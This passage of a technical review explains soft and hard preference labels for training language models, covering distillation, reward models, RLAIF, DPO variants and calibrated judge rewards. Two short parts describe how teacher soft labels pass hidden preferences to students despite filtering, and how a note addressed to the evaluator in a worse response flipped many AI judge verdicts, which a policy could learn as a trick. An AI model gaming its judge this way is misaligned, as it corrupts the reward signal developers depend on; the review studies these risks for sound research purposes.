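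To test soft labels directly, Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal. The student wrote continuations of ordinary texts, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. It acquired the preference more consistently, and with less training, than students that learned from hard labels. A few hundred distinct texts were enough to produce about 90% of the effect. The preference also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

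The student learned much of the preference from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Removing 43 of these tokens from the loss sharply reduced the effect, though it did not disappear when teacher and student came from the same base model. Filtering the training text is therefore not enough to prevent the transfer, because the probabilities can include words that never appear in the text. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million parameters and simple preferences, so the effect may differ in larger models and for other traits.

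A soft label over A, B, C and D discards the probabilities of all other tokens, so it should transmit fewer unrelated traits. Tang and colleagues didn't test labels this narrow. Narrow labels can still transmit preferences within a task, as the film-tagging experiment shows. Even when the teacher labelled public films instead of the user's own, giving fifteen probabilities per film, the students reached 53.8% to 58.0% accuracy on that user's tags, far above the new models without the user's habits.

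*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports a related leak. Teacher models memorised a set of examples, and students trained on the teachers' soft labels for some of those examples also learned something about the ones they had never seen. Anyone who trains on soft labels should therefore check the student for the teacher's unwanted preferences, and shouldn't assume that leaving private examples out of the student's training data keeps them private.

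## Soft labels for preferences and rewards

Developers can also use soft labels to train a chatbot on preferences. A judge model compares two responses to the same prompt, and its probability p that the first is better becomes the label. Because there are only two options, p describes the whole distribution. Developers can use the label to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to directly train the policy, which is the model that writes them.

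### The loss with a soft target

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that the first response is better:

P(first is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the same function as in Platt scaling, and the formula is equivalent to a softmax over the two scores. Writing d for the gap r₁ − r₂, the loss with a soft target is

L = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

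If p = 1, only the usual loss for hard labels remains, −ln σ(d). The derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so training widens the gap until the reward model's probability equals the label:

| Label p | Gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | No limit |

A hard label keeps pushing the two scores further apart unless similar pairs carry the opposite label. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores, so a larger gap tends to change its behaviour more.

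### Constitutional AI and clamping

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of people to judge which responses were less harmful. They gave this feedback model a conversation, one of 16 written principles picked at random, and two responses labelled (A) and (B). They then normalised the log-probabilities of the two answers and used the results as targets. They collected 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

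Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, but they give no figures for the improvement. They suspect that soft labels worked better because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, which is plausible, since the feedback model had no training after pretraining.

The researchers also tried a feedback model that reasoned before it answered. The model usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. A policy trained on these probabilities learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results.

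Clamping limits the reward gap. A label of 0.99 becomes 0.60, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 0.41, but a label of 0.65 also becomes 0.60, so the difference between the two labels is lost. When nearly every probability is extreme, clamping is close to adding the same amount of doubt to every hard label.

Clamped labels still carry some information about how much the chains agree if the reward model averages over similar pairs. In the earlier two-option example, where 70% of chains favour one option and 30% the other, the labels average 0.696 without clamping, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.83. With clamping, they average 0.54 and the gap is 0.16, which is still smaller than the 0.41 it learns for pairs on which all chains agree. Bai and colleagues note that proper soft labels would have required several chains for each comparison.

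### RLAIF and the two orders

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 choose between two responses numbered 1 and 2. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF is the same method with human feedback.) They applied a softmax to the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". To reduce position bias, they swapped the responses, asked again and averaged the two results.

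Suppose response X gets 0.8 when the judge sees it first and 0.6 when the judge sees it second:

| Order | Token "1" | Token "2" | Probability for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| X second | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0.7 |

We have to average the probabilities for the response, not for the token. Averaging the column for "1" would give 0.6, which mixes X's probability with the other response's. With the label 0.7, the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.85.

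Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on these soft labels with the cross-entropy loss above, then used it to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human preferences. In a direct comparison, they preferred the two policies equally often.

Reasoning before choosing raised PaLM 2's agreement with human preferences on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. But if each probability after reasoning is close to 0 or 1, averaging over both orders of the summaries gives a label near 0 or 1 when the two choices agree and near 0.5 when they don't. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different summary each time, for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

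A judge's distribution can also be used directly as a reward. In one experiment, the judge assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. One possible reason is that a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

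### Soft labels in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. It treats a response's log-probability, compared with its value before training, as the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy generates the whole response y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to its starting point. If h is the gap between the two rewards, the loss for a hard label is −ln σ(h). An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the soft loss given above with h in place of d, so training stops widening the gap when σ(h) = p.

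Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, argue that a policy should learn to write the better response, whereas cDPO trains it to reproduce the preference rate. If the judge finds two responses equally good, cDPO still pushes the policy to balance their probabilities.

Their alternative, geometric DPO (GDPO), replaces the preferred response's probability with the weighted geometric average π(y₁)ᵖ · π(y₂)¹⁻ᵖ, and swaps the exponents for the other response. When we subtract the logarithms, the exponents combine into a single factor:

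L = −ln σ((2p − 1) · h)

The factor is 1 for a hard label and 0 for a tie. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the policy towards the preferred response when p = 0.7 and β is the same:

| Policy's current σ(h) | DPO, hard label | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

At 0.9, cDPO pushes the policy back towards the worse response. GDPO never does this, because it uses the label to weight the pair rather than as a target.

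Furuta and colleagues labelled pairs with a large PaLM 2 model, using the softmax and both orders as in RLAIF, and rounded the same probabilities to get hard labels. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model. These are the shares of its responses that beat those of the large model:

| Dataset | DPO, hard label | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful replies | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
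| Harmless replies | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

GDPO scored two to three percentage points higher than DPO, which uses hard labels, while cDPO usually scored lower than DPO. cDPO fell furthest behind on a version of the planning data with no labels of 0.8 or above, where it scored 68.6%, DPO 84.8% and GDPO 86.9%. GDPO's gains are less certain than they look, because the large PaLM 2 model both supplied the labels and judged the results, and each setting had only one training run. The researchers also had to create new pairs to get enough moderate labels. On the original pairs, GDPO beat DPO by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

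cDPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62% on pairs that included GPT-4's responses. A soft target therefore seems right for a reward model, which has to estimate preferences, and a soft weight seems better for a policy, which has to act on them.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Hard labels are still the usual choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and calls the Bradley–Terry loss the most common way to train a reward model on such data. Methods that call a judge during training often use hard labels too. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a judge compares two chains of reasoning about a chest X-ray and must pick a winner, with no ties. The researchers randomise the order of the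 chains, so position bias adds noise without favouring either chain on average. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge picks a fixed number of winners from a group of research reports.

Less is public about the largest developers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use written criteria somewhere in training, but that these practices are often only partly documented. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's judge ranks candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons and that DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge. It adds that none of the reports on DeepSeek's and Kimi's judges state whether the scores are calibrated.

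Soft preference labels have become easier to get. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a judge's repeated verdicts, stated numbers or log-probabilities can all supply them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that gives a probability for each possible rating of a response, and combines the probabilities for two responses into a table covering every pair of ratings. The earlier judge gives both responses a 7 with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives the first an 8 and the second a 6. If the two ratings were independent, with the same individual probabilities, the first response would get the higher rating with probability 0.64, and the two would tie with probability 0.36.

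Decision models, released in 2026, return a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 of them with judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, that write a verdict and a probability. On pairs with a known better response, ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.132 for the decision models and from 0.038 to 0.087 for the written judgments. The best-calibrated decision model, Jev 1.14, chose the right response in 82% of the pairs in JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, compared with 95% for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. A single pass can therefore give well-calibrated probabilities, but it doesn't make the judge as accurate as one that reasons.

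### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge's calibrated probability could replace an answer key in reinforcement learning. Their judge, a decision model with 26 billion parameters that their own company built, scores one response at a time. The reward has three steps:

1. Ask whether the final answer is correct, with the options in both orders, and average the probabilities of "correct".
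2. Adjust the average by Platt scaling, fitted once on 1,024 marked answers from four other models.
3. Use the result as the reward, without showing the judge the right answer.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with an above-average reward. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the first answer gets a weight of +0.2 in the update, the second gets 0 and the other two get −0.1 each. If we rounded the rewards to 0 or 1, all four would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

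Every run used the same settings except for the reward. These are the accuracies on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, after 100 training steps:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Softmax over the option letters | 75.5% |
| Decision model's probability | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a necessary control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. The decision model's reward did as well as the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.75 to +1.50 points.

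The study doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy. The softmax reward came from the decision model's base model, with the same averaging and Platt scaling, and was less well calibrated during training (its ECE was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the decision model). But the 1.3-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, and each reward had only one run. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately could not help there. The study also had no run with the judge's verdicts rounded to 0 or 1, so it can't compare soft rewards with hard ones.

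The reward was less reliable on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the model on only the 1,758 problems that the original had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the same problems with the answer key, though this difference could again be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to Platt scaling fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. Any correction fails in this way when it is applied to harder questions than those used to fit it.

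The average overconfidence can't fully explain the weaker training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding 0.11 to every answer's reward would change nothing. Training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong answers 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. The difference was made smaller partly on purpose, because in this run the judge also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred marked answers to hard problems, but have not yet tried this in training.

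### The case for hard labels

Hard labels are simple and work with any judge, including commercial models that don't return log-probabilities. They fit the standard data format and loss. If the judge reasons before answering, soft labels also add little unless we sample several reasoning chains.

Money for those extra chains, or for extra annotators, may also be better spent on more pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each, using the annotators' vote shares as soft labels. The judge did worse than judges trained on a larger set with single hard labels, which the paper attributes to the larger set's greater variety. This agrees with the earlier result that a student model learns more from one random label for each of many questions than from precise labels for a few.

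A more serious objection is that soft labels can make a judge's bias look like uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives a response a 0.95 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, the same as for a judge that gives 0.6 in both orders, but the first judge is mostly reacting to position, while the second is unsure which response is better. A reward model trained on this label learns that the two responses are nearly equal, even if one is much better. The problem varies widely between judges. Subramanian found that swapping the responses changed 38.6% of the verdicts of Kev-4B, a small decision model, but only 7.7% to 12.9% of those of the strongest judges.

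Keeping both probabilities is therefore worthwhile, because it lets us leave out pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. GDPO has a similar effect, because it gives a label of 0.6 only a fifth of the weight of a certain label. If we rounded the average to a hard label, a verdict that depends mostly on position would get the same weight as a clear one.

Averaging over orders doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Suppose this preference halves the odds of the shorter response:

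| Probability for the shorter response without the bias | Soft label with the bias | Hard label with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | Shorter response |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | Longer response |

In the first row, the bias doesn't show in the hard label, but it makes the soft label less certain than it should be. In the second row, both labels are wrong, but the hard label gives full confidence to the wrong response, while the soft label is only moderately wrong. Hard labels are therefore safer when most pairs have a clear winner, and soft labels when many pairs are close. All the decision models that Subramanian tested had some bias of this kind. Their accuracy fell by 13 to 33 percentage points when the worse response was the more elaborate one.

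Neither kind of label protects against a response that manipulates the judge. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse response in each pair. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of the decision models' correct verdicts, and 23% for Jev 1.14, which had the lowest ECE of all the judges. A policy could learn such tricks during training, so a low ECE on ordinary responses is not enough to make a judge safe as a reward.

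Correcting bias in the labels before training can matter more than choosing between soft and hard labels. *DeDPO* (2026) applied a debiasing method from causal inference to cheap synthetic preference labels used to train image generators. The corrected labels worked significantly better than the uncorrected ones, and the resulting models performed as well as or better than those trained entirely on human labels.
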